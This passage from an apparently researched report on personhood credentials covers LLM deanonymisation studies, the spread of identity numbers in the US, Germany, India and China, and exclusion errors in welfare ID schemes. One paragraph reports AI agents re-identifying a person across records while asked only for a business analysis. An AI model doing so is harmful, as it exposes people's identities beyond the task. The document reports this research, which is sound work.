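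Timing can also reveal which account is Ana's. If she enrols at 14:02 and a new account appears on the forum at 14:05 from the same network address, an issuer and a forum that compare logs can guess that it is hers. Anyone can make some of these comparisons on a public blockchain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the more private version of BioBind leaves the issuing of credentials, the nullifiers and the payments that fund each address visible.

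Governments can also demand the logs. Kim Hamilton Duffy, a former head of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, said in a discussion covered by Biometric Update that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent platforms hundreds of subpoenas for the identities behind accounts, some of which were perhaps critical of the government. A forum that only checks an anonymous credential has no name to hand over, but it may still have network addresses and device details, which an internet provider or phone company can often trace to a customer.

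### Recognising people by what they write

The last route does not involve the credential system. A pseudonym conceals Ana's name but not her vocabulary, job or opinions, and language models have made these easy to search for.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to linking one person's pseudonyms at two services, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, a year apart, and added 5,000 profiles of other people as decoys. AI models summarised the comments, found similar profiles, chose the best candidate and ranked the matches by plausibility. When its guesses were restricted so that 99% were correct, the system still linked about a third of the users, while an older statistical method linked almost none.

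Lermen and colleagues also tried to find people's real names. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave summaries of the remaining information to an AI agent with web access. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In a larger test, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% accuracy, the models found 45.1% of the matches and the older method found 0.1%.

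These success rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues point out that anyone who posts a link to their LinkedIn profile may not have been careful about what else they revealed. They expect the low rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to more cautious people, because a well-calibrated system can decline to answer when it has little evidence.

Newer models can sometimes name a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more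 than 500 posts in the past year.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the writer of 92% of stories by people it rated as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unfamiliar. Most people have published little under their own names, so a model cannot identify them from memory alone. Journalists, academics and prolific posters are at much greater risk.

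AI agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents two tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both. When asked only for an ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70 to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0 to 25%. Instructions to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to 7% but also made its analysis somewhat worse. A forum that uses an AI agent to study its users could therefore accidentally link Ana's pseudonym to a customer record.

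Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* that removing account details does not reliably keep users anonymous. They studied relay services that forward people's questions to an AI company without their names or network addresses, much as an unlinkable credential would let someone in without a name. They tried to match the anonymous conversations to users' earlier, identified ones. They re-identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of roughly 30 users of AI coding tools, and for up to 10% of 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot. In both cases, they limited the share of unknown users mistaken for known ones to at most 10%.

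Pham and colleagues also tested tools that rewrite text to hide its author, and these made almost no difference. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting with AI helped only partly. They also found that models rarely refuse to name an author, and that deleting old posts does not remove them from models that have already learned from them. *I Am No One* (2026) proposes a more targeted tool, which profiles a writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, then paraphrases the text to disguise them. Better paraphrasing may defeat a model that relies on style. It will help less against Lermen and colleagues' method, which also uses facts about people's work, schooling and interests. Ana would have to leave those facts out of her posts.

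Personhood credentials do not cause this problem, because Ana's posts would be just as recognisable if she had signed up with an email address. But a strict one-per-person limit can make it worse. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, which matched people's comments across film forums, the system linked 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. Someone limited to one permanent pseudonym per service cannot spread such clues across new accounts, so every post adds to the same profile.

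Unlinkability protects people much better when they write nothing. A vote on a bus route or a claim for a free trial leaves only a nullifier and some technical data, so a language model has no text to analyse. Unlinkability therefore works best for counting people and worst for long-running discussions, where critics of a government or an employer may need it most.

### What enrolment still has to recognise

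The defenders are right that the credential removes the shared key from the services' databases, so a thief would have to match the files by name or by what each person wrote. The credential also blocks the gradual spread that worried the HEW committee. The forum's code for Ana is useless to a bank, where she has a different code.

The opponents are right about enrolment. An issuer still has to compare something about Ana that stays the same to check that she has not enrolled before, unless it enrols everyone at once, as a pseudonym party does. Having several issuers does not solve this, because two that keep lists of passport numbers can join them and see who has enrolled with both.

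By the 1973 criteria and the 1983 reasoning, the information an issuer uses to recognise people comes close to being a universal identifier, though the code a service receives is not one. The legal safeguards for such identifiers, including a fixed purpose, a ban on other uses and independent oversight, therefore make sense for the enrolment list even if nobody can trace the credential. The list deserves particular care if it contains iris data, because people cannot replace their irises. By contrast, the 1936 regulation that introduced Social Security numbers let a worker with a good reason change their number, and a state can replace a passport whose number has leaked.

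## Whether identifiers stay within their original purpose

Restricting an enrolment list to one purpose protects it only while the restriction lasts. Specialists use the term "function creep" for the spread of an identifier or database beyond the purposes it was created for. Humanistische Union warned in 1976 that officials would extend a personal number to more and more fields, and the record since then largely supports the warning. But most of the extensions happened openly, through statutes, decrees and court rulings, and a few limits held.

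### From pension accounts to a general key

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to record workers' earnings. According to Puckett's official history, *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), state unemployment agencies used the number almost from the start, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one, so within months the Social Security Board was giving numbers to anyone who applied. In its first regulation, in 1937, the Board promised to keep its records confidential. This bound the Board's staff but did not stop others from asking people for their numbers.

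In 1943, *Executive Order 9397* called for a "single, unduplicated" numbering system in the interest of economy. It required federal agencies that needed a new system of permanent account numbers to use the Social Security number. Few did until they bought computers in the 1960s, after which uses of the number multiplied.

| Year | New use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Records of federal employees | Civil Service Commission |
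| 1969 | Military identification | Department of Defense |
| 1970 | Bank and securities accounts | Congress |
| 1977 | Members of households receiving food stamps | Congress |
| 1981 | Adults living with children who apply for school lunches | Congress |
| 1986 | Dependents over five on a tax return | Congress |
| 1996 | Professional licences, divorce decrees and death certificates | Congress |
| 2004 | Voter registration by people without a driver's licence | Congress |

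Each of these uses had a plausible reason, and none created a national identifier on its own. The Privacy Act of 1974 did not slow their spread. Congress authorised or required new uses in 14 of the 23 years from 1975 to 1997. Many of the new laws fell under Section 7's exception for federal statutes, so they also narrowed people's right to refuse. Section 7 does not cover businesses, so they could adopt new uses without a law.

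Later efforts to reverse the spread of the Social Security number achieved little. In 1999 Congress repealed a rule that had put the number on driver's licences, and in 2008 President George W. Bush made its use in new federal systems optional. By then the number was on tens of millions of Medicare cards. In 2004, according to Puckett, 41 states had public records that displayed people's numbers.

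### Joining the American files in 2025 and 2026

A common number makes it easy to join files, but for decades the Privacy Act discouraged American agencies from doing so, and a 1988 amendment required a written agreement before they could match records by computer. On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate them, as far as the law allowed. It also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

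In March 2025 Trump ordered the Social Security Administration to open its databases to election officials. The Department of Homeland Security already ran a system called SAVE, which Congress had created in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for public benefits. In May 2025 the department connected SAVE to the master file of Social Security numbers, which covers most Americans, and let states upload their entire voter rolls.

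A state now submits a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and returns the full number and a citizenship status to the department. SAVE then reports to the state either that the voter is a citizen or that it needs more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the state has to ask the voter for proof.

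The Social Security Administration did not collect its citizenship data to check voters' eligibility, and its records can still list people as foreigners after they have become citizens. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports government figures showing that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,300. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to Truthdig's *Judge: SAVE Act 'Trampled' Voter Privacy*. At least three citizens temporarily lost their registration.

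In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the expanded system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). She held that it violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and the Privacy Act's limits on sharing records. The agencies had also launched it without the public notice the Privacy Act requires. Sooknanan traced the Privacy Act to the outcry over the National Data Center and found that the agencies had built the kind of central data bank Congress had meant to prevent.

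The ruling was in effect for three months. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one to suspend it, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). On 25 September the U.S. Supreme Court let the system run again while the appeal continues (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The majority concluded that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the privacy statutes, because it bars anyone from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with the immigration authorities "notwithstanding any other provision" of law.

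Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and two others dissented. Jackson read the 1996 clause as limiting officials and agencies, not other statutes, so Congress's ban on disclosure would survive it. She also objected that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised voters. The order is provisional, and a final ruling could go the other way. But if the majority's reading stands, a clause Congress wrote about immigration in 1996 opened a pension database to voter checks nearly thirty years later, without any legislator having to vote for that use.

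In the same month, a stricter limit on tax records held. After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the tax authority from giving taxpayers' data to other agencies except under detailed conditions. In July 2025 the authority began processing requests from immigration officers for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that an appeals court upheld an order blocking the practice on 8 September 2026. The law required the officers to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the tax authority had accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the complaint that the block hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

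The tax law probably held up better because it specifies what an agency must provide when making this kind of request. The judges could compare the procedure with the statute, and no later clause overrode the statute's requirements. The protection still came late, because the tax authority had already handed over 47,289 records.

### Germany: a promise that lasted fourteen years

West German legislators rejected a general personal number in 1976. In 2007 the federal government began giving every resident an eleven-digit tax number, which critics pointed out could serve the same purpose. Officials answered that they would use it only for tax, according to Humanistische Union's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Identifikationsnummer*, a comment on the bill that later ended this restriction.

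The promise also helped the number survive a test case, which the Federal Fiscal Court rejected in 2012. Humanistische Union's *Behördeninternes Ordnungsmerkmal oder Personenkennzeichen* objects that the judges accepted the government's description of the number as an internal filing mark without seriously examining how it might weaken the separation between authorities. A statement published by LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, argues that the number could be considered constitutional only because it was used solely for tax purposes.

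In January 2021 the Bundestag removed that condition. The Register Modernisation Act makes the tax number a general identifier in 56 public registers. According to Humanistische Union, officials could now combine information that includes health data, the register of debtors and welfare claims. The government wanted to spare people from giving one office a document that another office already has, such as a birth certificate. The law does not merge the registers, and it provides for intermediaries between different branches of the administration and for a "data cockpit", a web page where citizens can see which authorities have exchanged data about them.

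The experts who disagreed in 2020 about whether the constitution allows a general number also disagreed about these safeguards. According to one opinion for the Bundestag, the data cockpit cannot make up for the power the state gains by being able to connect different areas of a person's life. This is a fair criticism of a page that only displays exchanges, because a citizen learns of an exchange too late to prevent it. The page would protect her much better if she could stop an exchange before it happened.

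Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Registermodernisierungsgesetz* (2021) announced a constitutional complaint, but authorities have continued building the system. In July 2026 the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Registermodernisierung* (2026) reported a successful pilot of data exchange between the federal employment agency and the Federal Office of Administration. In August the Walsroder Zeitung's *Die Nummer für alle* (2026) described a government plan to widen access to the identification number. Other authorities may already use it for specific purposes but often have to delete it after finishing a case. Relaxing that rule would remove a practical obstacle to linking their files, because the number could stay in them permanently.

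Menhard (2026), in *Niedrige Hürden für Datenaustausch, hohe Hürden für Transparenz und Widerspruch*, reports the latest step, a decision on 3 December 2026 by the IT Planning Council, which coordinates federal and state government computer systems. Authorities are to exchange citizens' data without the citizens' direct involvement, and anyone who wants to object will need considerable time and organisation.

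Germany is the clearest case of function creep among these, because the government stated a narrow purpose, a court upheld the number on that understanding, and parliament then changed the purpose by ordinary law. This change does not show that the 1983 judgment failed, since the data remain in separate registers and the law restricts each exchange. But the government no longer needs years to match the whole population's records, a delay the 1976 critics counted on.

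### Aadhaar: a number meant for many uses

In 2009, India's government set up the authority that issues Aadhaar, a twelve-digit identity number. About a third of the population had no birth certificate, and the government wanted to stop people from claiming welfare under several names. Aadhaar was therefore also a national defence against Sybil attacks. Enrolment centres recorded ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph to check that nobody enrolled twice. By July 2024, India had issued more than 1.38 billion numbers, according to Larkin and DiResta.

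When Ana's bank or ration shop needs to verify her identity, it sends her Aadhaar number and a fingerprint to the central database, which answers yes or no. From the beginning, the planners intended many organisations to use this service. It is hard to say when Aadhaar exceeded its purpose, because no use falls outside the purpose of a number that anyone may use for anything. Hungary's constitutional court objected to that country's national number for the same reason in 1991.

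Nearly a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar before Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. Section 57 let companies and individuals use Aadhaar to verify identity for any purpose under a law or a contract. On 26 September 2018, four of five judges of India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Act, including the requirement to use Aadhaar for welfare payments. But they struck down private use by contract, which they thought would allow companies to exploit people's data commercially. They also stopped banks and phone companies from requiring customers to link their accounts to Aadhaar, and cut the time the authority could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months.

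Justice Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. He thought the government had wrongly passed it as a money bill, a procedure in which the upper house cannot block a law. He also argued that the shared number makes it possible to link separate databases. The majority answered that Aadhaar's own database holds little information, but anyone who has both a bank's and a hospital's files could use the number to join them without that database.

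Private use of Aadhaar returned in two steps. A 2019 amendment deleted Section 57 but let banks and phone companies check customers through Aadhaar if the customers agreed, and let the government permit further uses by rules. In January 2025, new rules opened these checks to private organisations generally, for purposes that include "ease of living" and better access to services. Organisations must apply through the responsible ministry, and people must be free to refuse. Larkin and DiResta report that private companies gained access to Aadhaar's face recognition in February 2025.

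The government can argue that private use of Aadhaar now respects the 2018 judgment, because the judges objected to private use based only on a contract, and there is now a statute, rules and an approval procedure. But the permitted purpose of "ease of living" excludes almost nothing, so the limit depends on how often ministries refuse requests. People may also have little real freedom to refuse. Larkin and DiResta found that most banking and health care still required Aadhaar, although the Supreme Court had limited compulsion. Aadhaar also remains a condition for food rations.

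Even so, 90% of Aadhaar users were at least somewhat satisfied with it in a 2019 survey that Larkin and DiResta cite. But wider use creates more copies of the number. In October 2023, details of about 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar and passport numbers, appeared for sale on the dark web. Press reports traced them to a medical research body's COVID-19 testing records rather than to Aadhaar's central database, so even perfect security for that database would not have prevented the leak.

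### China hides names from platforms but not from the police

Chinese law has required online platforms to check their users' real identities since 2017, which left many companies holding names and identity numbers. Rules for a national network identity service, issued by the Ministry of Public Security, the internet regulator and four other departments, took effect in July 2025. Users prove their identity to a state app with an official document and a face scan. The app then issues a digital certificate and a "network number", a string of letters and digits that shows nothing about the person.

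A platform that accepts the service learns that the user is genuine without receiving a name, and generally may not ask for more. This better protects users' privacy from companies and from hackers who steal their data. The service resembles the European wallet in this respect. About six million people had signed up for the service by the time the government published the final rules in May 2025.

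The state, however, runs the check and knows whose number it is. Chinese police could already demand a user's identity from a platform, but they no longer have to ask each company separately. If platforms store the same network number, it could also link their records. In 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the draft to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity, and her criticism soon disappeared from the social network Weibo.

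Enrolment is still voluntary under the rules. The service matters for proof of personhood because it could truthfully be advertised as anonymous to every website, even though China's police ministry can turn a code back into a person and people have little prospect of challenging it. In Austria, the authority that can do this is subject to a statute and independent courts.

### Records that changed hands

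In 2016, the Afghan government began building the Afghan Personnel and Pay System with American money to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. The system checked that each person on the payroll was real and drew only one salary. *MIT Technology Review* reported in August 2021 that it held about half a million records, each with some forty fields, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit. People familiar with the system told the magazine that there was no policy for deleting its data, even in an emergency.

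When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they could use the records to identify their former enemies. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban had held one former commander for twelve days in Kandahar and scanned his fingerprints and irises to check them against a database. It could not establish how systematically the Taliban used the systems they had captured. Even so, a new regime can turn such records against the people listed in them, as the Dutch population registers of 1940 had already shown.

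Bangladesh put Rohingya refugees' data to a new use without a change of government. From 2018 Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, jointly registered refugees who had fled Myanmar's army and gave them the cards they needed to get aid. Human Rights Watch found in 2021 that Bangladesh had passed data on at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar, including photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could decide whom it would take back.

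Almost all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that nobody had told them about the data sharing before they registered. UNHCR disputed this, saying that staff had asked separately for permission to share the data and had told refugees they would receive aid even if they refused. Even if UNHCR's account is right, people who depended on the registering authority for food had to decide whether refusing was safe. World's critics in Kenya objected to paid consent for much the same reason.

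In both countries, the database changed hands without hacking, because whoever controlled it handed it over or lost power. Encryption would have helped only if the new holder could not get the keys.

### What Estonia's logs can do

Estonia has nearly everything that opponents of a universal identifier fear. Each resident has one personal code for life, and the compulsory identity card gives access to every government service and most private transactions. Yet Larkin and DiResta found little controversy about the programme, which they attribute partly to its long history and general trust in the government.

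Estonian authorities keep their data in separate databases and exchange it through X-Road. The Data Tracker shows citizens who has looked at their records, when and for what purpose. If a police officer looks up a former partner, that person can see it and complain. In 1983, German judges worried that citizens could not tell who knew what about them. An access log addresses that worry more directly than Hungary's separate numbers do.

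A log mostly restrains individual officials, though. If the Estonian parliament allowed the tax office to read health records, the Data Tracker would list each lookup as lawful. A log also cannot stop mistakes, such as the one in 2020 that let customers of online pharmacies see other patients' prescriptions. As with the Nordic numbers, no anti-democratic government has yet tested the Estonian system. Estonia does plan for an invasion, and since 2017 it has had an agreement to keep copies of essential databases in Luxembourg. Those copies would let the state carry on, but an occupier could still reach the originals.

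Britain could destroy its National Identity Register in 2011 because few people had enrolled and nothing important relied on it yet. The American government could not have done the same with Social Security numbers in 1973, because too much already depended on them.

### Which safeguards could a private issuer have?

A stated purpose is the easiest safeguard for a private issuer to copy, but the German and American cases suggest that it gives little protection by itself. A company can change its terms without asking a parliament, or go bankrupt and have its data sold. When the American genetic testing company 23andMe failed in 2025, a court let a non-profit led by its co-founder buy the business, along with the genetic data of some 15 million customers. In Europe, the GDPR requires private issuers to keep to their stated purposes, and regulators can fine them, but a worldwide issuer also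 has users in countries with no such law.

World's uses have already widened, from a currency giveaway in 2023 to employers' video-call checks in 2026. People agree to each use, unlike when a government links its files without asking, but few of those who had their eyes scanned for tokens in 2023 could have expected the later uses.

A precise statute like the American tax law would protect people better. Parliament could, for example, let an issuer use an iris list only to detect second enrolments and bar authorities from demanding access for anything else. No issuer can give itself that protection, and each country could grant it only within its own territory. A private issuer does have the advantage that it can contest a government's demand in court, whereas the American tax authority answers to the same president as the immigration officers and processed their requests until taxpayers'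 groups sued.

Technical limits matter most where the law has failed, as it did in Kabul. An issuer that never records which credential each person received cannot reveal it to a new regime. Rebuilding World's iris codes takes the pieces held by two of its three operators, so someone who seized one operator would get nothing useful. If two operators destroyed their pieces in an emergency, nobody could recover the list. These protections work only if the operators are in countries that the same government cannot pressure, and if they have agreed in advance who declares an emergency.

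The same design also limits how the system could be repurposed. Because the parties never learn whom a new iris matches, a police force that got hold of the system could learn little more than that a suspect had enrolled. To learn which account was the suspect's, it would need new software on several operators' machines. It might instead target the phone app, because the app's developer could issue an update that sends out each user's secret. Outsiders can guard against that only if they can inspect the app's software and confirm that people's phones are running the same version.

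A private issuer could also offer something like Estonia's log by having each operator publish how many comparisons it has made, so that anyone could check the total against the number of enrolments. If a million people had applied in a month and the operators had made three million comparisons, the other two million would need an explanation. This would expose bulk misuse, but a few extra searches for named individuals would go unnoticed among the ordinary refusals and repeat scans.

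None of this limits how many services ask for the proof. The Social Security number spread through American business because it was easy to ask for and nearly everyone had one. An unlinkable credential used by most of the population would be just as easy to demand. A job site, a landlord and a newspaper could all require it without being able to join their records. The European wallet rules restrict this a little by making websites register and declare what they will request, and by protecting people who do not have a wallet. A private issuer could likewise approve each service and refuse employers who make the check compulsory. But it would lose customers by doing so, and Adler and colleagues count an issuer's power to choose which services may use its credentials among the risks.

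## Who is shut out when identity checks become a condition of access

A service that requires a credential turns away anyone who cannot produce it, including people who are entitled to use the service. Specialists call the refusal of an entitled person an exclusion error. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from welfare, because several governments have required identity checks for food, wages, pensions or medical care.

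Honest people fail these checks for three main reasons. Some never enrol, often because they lack a document or live far from an office. Others enrol, but the check does not recognise them, perhaps because years of manual work have worn down their fingerprints. Still others lose access after a change such as a lost phone or a new surname. A better scanner may help people with worn fingerprints, but not someone without a birth certificate.

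### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest welfare programme sells subsidised grain through licensed ration shops. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, households used to collect their grain by showing a ration card. The state then gave shops machines that checked customers' fingerprints against the Aadhaar database. A household could pass this check only if officials had linked at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card.

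Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with the state's cooperation. They randomized the order in which 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, would start using the machines. The subdistricts that started later were the comparison group.

The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage, the share of grain that the government pays for but households never receive. The average household got as much grain as before, but collecting it cost about 17% more in time and money. Nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number when the experiment began, and the value of what they received fell by about 10%. That figure is an average, so it can include households that lost all their subsidised food in a given month.

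The check probably failed to reduce leakage because a fingerprint shows that a real customer came to the shop, but not how much grain she took home. Dealers could still hand over four kilograms and record five.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much new grain to send. If a shop had received 1,000 kilograms and its machine had recorded sales of 800, officials assumed that the other 200 were still in the shop and sent only 800 the next month. A dealer who had already sold those 200 kilograms on the black market now had too little for his customers. Leakage fell sharply, but between a fifth and a third of the grain the state saved came out of genuine households' rations. This estimate relies on comparisons over time as well as the lottery, so it is somewhat less secure than the result for the fingerprint check.

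Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how officials managed the transition. For instance, the state could have written off the missing stock before it began to count.

Averages also reveal little about the worst cases. In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card because it wasn't linked to an Aadhaar number. Her mother said she died of hunger, but the government attributed her death to malaria.

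### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier found much better results in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) tested a card that stored its holder's fingerprints and bank details. A local agent put the card in a handheld device, which checked the recipient's fingerprint against the card's record before the agent paid out the money. The government used the cards for pensions and a programme that guarantees rural households paid work.

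The researchers again drew lots, this time among 296 subdistricts. They assigned 112 to get the cards first and 45 to get them last, and used the rest as a buffer so that they had time to carry out their surveys. More than two years separated the two groups. The results for the work programme were:

| Outcome | Change in the subdistricts that got the cards first |
|---|---|
| Time to collect a payment | 22 minutes less |
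| Wait for wages after finishing work | 5.8 to 10 days shorter |
| Household earnings from the programme | 24% higher |
| Government spending on the programme | No change |
| Leakage | Down 12.7 percentage points, or 41% |
| Households that got any work | Up 7.1 percentage points, from 42% |

Pension leakage also fell by almost half, and enrolment in the pension scheme did not change. More than 90% of recipients who had used the new payments preferred them to the old system. The programme cut leakage from the work scheme by an estimated $38.5 million a year, over nine times what it cost to run in that scheme.

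The government achieved this even though only about half of payments had moved to the new system after two years. Anyone without a card could still collect cash from the same agent, who recorded the payment on paper.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

The paper list is the most important difference for exclusion. Andhra Pradesh switched a village over only when at least 40% of its beneficiaries had cards, and it kept paying those without cards. In Jharkhand, a household without a linked number had no secure way to get its grain.

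The two states also faced different kinds of theft. Officials in Andhra Pradesh often claimed wages in the names of real people who had done no work and knew nothing about the claims. A fingerprint check makes that much harder because the person has to be there. The researchers found that all the gains in payments went to people with cards.

Payments became faster for everyone in the villages that switched, with or without a card, because Andhra Pradesh had replaced distant post offices with agents who lived in the village. Jharkhand kept the same ration dealers and gave them a machine. Andhra Pradesh also spent as much as before, so the money that officials could no longer steal went to workers, while Jharkhand sent less grain.

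According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, a summary of the study, Andhra Pradesh has more administrative capacity than many of its peers, and others may struggle to copy its smartcard programme. Even there, the programme had failed in these same districts before the government restarted it with different banks.

The study also does not prove that nobody lost out. Muralidharan and colleagues found no household worse off than the household at the same rank in the comparison group, but this compares whole distributions, so individual households could still have lost out. Their final survey sampled 8,774 households. If the cards had cut off one recipient in a thousand, the survey would have included at most about nine such households, too few to distinguish from chance.

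### Uganda: one card for the clinic and the pension

Uganda introduced its national identity card, known as Ndaga Muntu, in 2014, mainly for national security. Clinics and the pension scheme later made it a condition of access. In *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a report by a human rights centre at New York University and two Ugandan organisations, Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues (2021) calculated from official figures that 23 to 33% of adults had no card. By March 2020 the issuing authority had printed 18.3 million cards but handed over only 15.2 million, leaving about three million uncollected or undelivered.

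Until 2019, patients could use public health centres without showing one particular document. In February 2021, the researchers were at a health centre in Kayunga when a pregnant woman, Rebecca, arrived bleeding. Staff told her that they would not treat her without her identity card. At another centre, health workers relented only after a sick child went into convulsions and an angry crowd gathered. That centre then stopped insisting on the card.

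Enrolment did not guarantee access either. The state pays a cash grant to people over 80, but Okye, a blind man of 88, had a card that understated his age by nine years and no birth certificate to prove his real age. Correcting an error or replacing a card cost at least 50,000 shillings (about $14), or twenty days' income for someone living at the international extreme poverty line. About 42% of Ugandans lived below that line. Officials checking the records found at least 50,000 older people with errors on their cards or no registration, in a country with roughly 197,700 people over 80. Fingerprint scanners also regularly failed to read the prints of older people who had done years of manual labour, and relatives had to carry some of them to the payment point to attempt the scan.

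Cioffi and colleagues interviewed more than 459 people in six districts, including 162 health workers and administrators. They did not choose interviewees at random and had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot establish what share of patients clinics turned away. The interviews are much stronger evidence that refusals happened, since clinic staff described them too. In its response to the report, the identity authority did not dispute the suffering and told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that it was "deeply saddened by the pain our clients are experiencing".

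### Kenya: the Nubians and the Huduma Namba

Kenya's Nubians descend largely from Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought there over a century ago. In 2019 the Nubian Rights Forum challenged the Huduma Namba, an identity number the government planned to give every resident and require for public services. Kenyans needed an existing identity document to register. The forum argued that Nubians had trouble getting one because officials made them prove their nationality before special vetting committees. Two African human rights bodies had already found that Kenya discriminated against Nubians in this way.

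The High Court of Kenya's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020) rejected the discrimination claim because the law creating the Huduma Namba applied to everyone, and the vetting came from an older law that the forum had not challenged. The judges also found the evidence weak. The main witness, a retired policeman named Ahmed Khalil Kafe, had lost his identity card in about 1972 and applied for a new one in 2018. Officials told him they had no record of his fingerprints, and without a card he could not get a Huduma Namba. The judges thought his account inconsistent and noted that he had waited 46 years to apply.

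Another witness testified that the forum had helped more than 3,200 people apply for documents, and that Nubians in the Kibra district of Nairobi could apply for identity cards only on the two days a week when the committees sat. The High Court took the forum's cooperation with officials, including a letter of thanks, as a sign that the community was content with progress, but the cooperation could equally mean that its members needed help to get a document other Kenyans got without help.

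The ruling shows how a neutral rule can extend an existing exclusion. The new law did not mention Nubians, but anyone whom the vetting committees had refused a card would automatically be unable to get the number. The judges accepted that some people without documents, or with poor fingerprints, might lose access to services, but did not think this made the system unconstitutional. They made a comprehensive regulatory framework a condition of going ahead, and wrote that it should cover how such people would enrol.

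The government issued regulations in October 2020, but the forum responded that they did not address exclusion, according to the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Kenya*. The forum, a campaign group, estimated that up to five million people were at risk, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's Huduma Namba digital ID scheme could exclude millions of citizens*.

In October 2021 the High Court stopped the cards for a different reason. Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* explains that the government had not carried out the data protection assessment that Kenyan law required, the same omission that later counted against World. The Court of Appeal refused to suspend the ruling, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*. The ruling gave people at risk of exclusion a reprieve, but it did not protect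 them from being excluded by a later scheme.

The next scheme, the Maisha Namba, has gone ahead since a court lifted a halt on it in August 2024 (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*). In June 2026 an official said that the state had produced over 1.5 million national identity cards in five months (Ibrahim, 2026, *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*). Uganda's experience is a reason to ask how many of these cards have reached their owners.

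### What an error rate means for 100 million people

Suppose a platform with 100 million users requires proof of personhood, and the check wrongly refuses 0.1% or 1% of them. The harm depends on whether the same people fail every time.

| | 0.1% failure rate | 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same people always fail: users shut out | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures are random: users who fail twice in a row | 100 | 10,000 |
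| Failures are random: users who fail at least once in 50 checks | 4.9 million | 39.5 million |

Random failures inconvenience many people, but trying again usually works. Lasting failures affect fewer people but shut them out completely. The failures in India, Uganda and Kenya were mostly lasting, since someone whose fingerprints have worn away will keep failing the scan. A company that publishes only an average failure rate therefore leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the same people fail every time.

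The rates can also add up. If 1% of users cannot enrol, 1% of the rest fail the check, and 1% of those who pass later lose access, the platform shuts out almost three million people. The true number may be higher, given how many Ugandan adults had no card after six years.

Personhood credentials could shut people out for every reason found in the welfare studies. Someone may have no passport, live far from an Orb or be unwilling to have their eyes scanned. An Orb may wrongly match a newcomer with someone already enrolled, although this should be very rare at World's present size. If Ana lost her phone and had no back-up, she could no longer prove that her forum pseudonym, with its posts, contacts and reputation, was hers.

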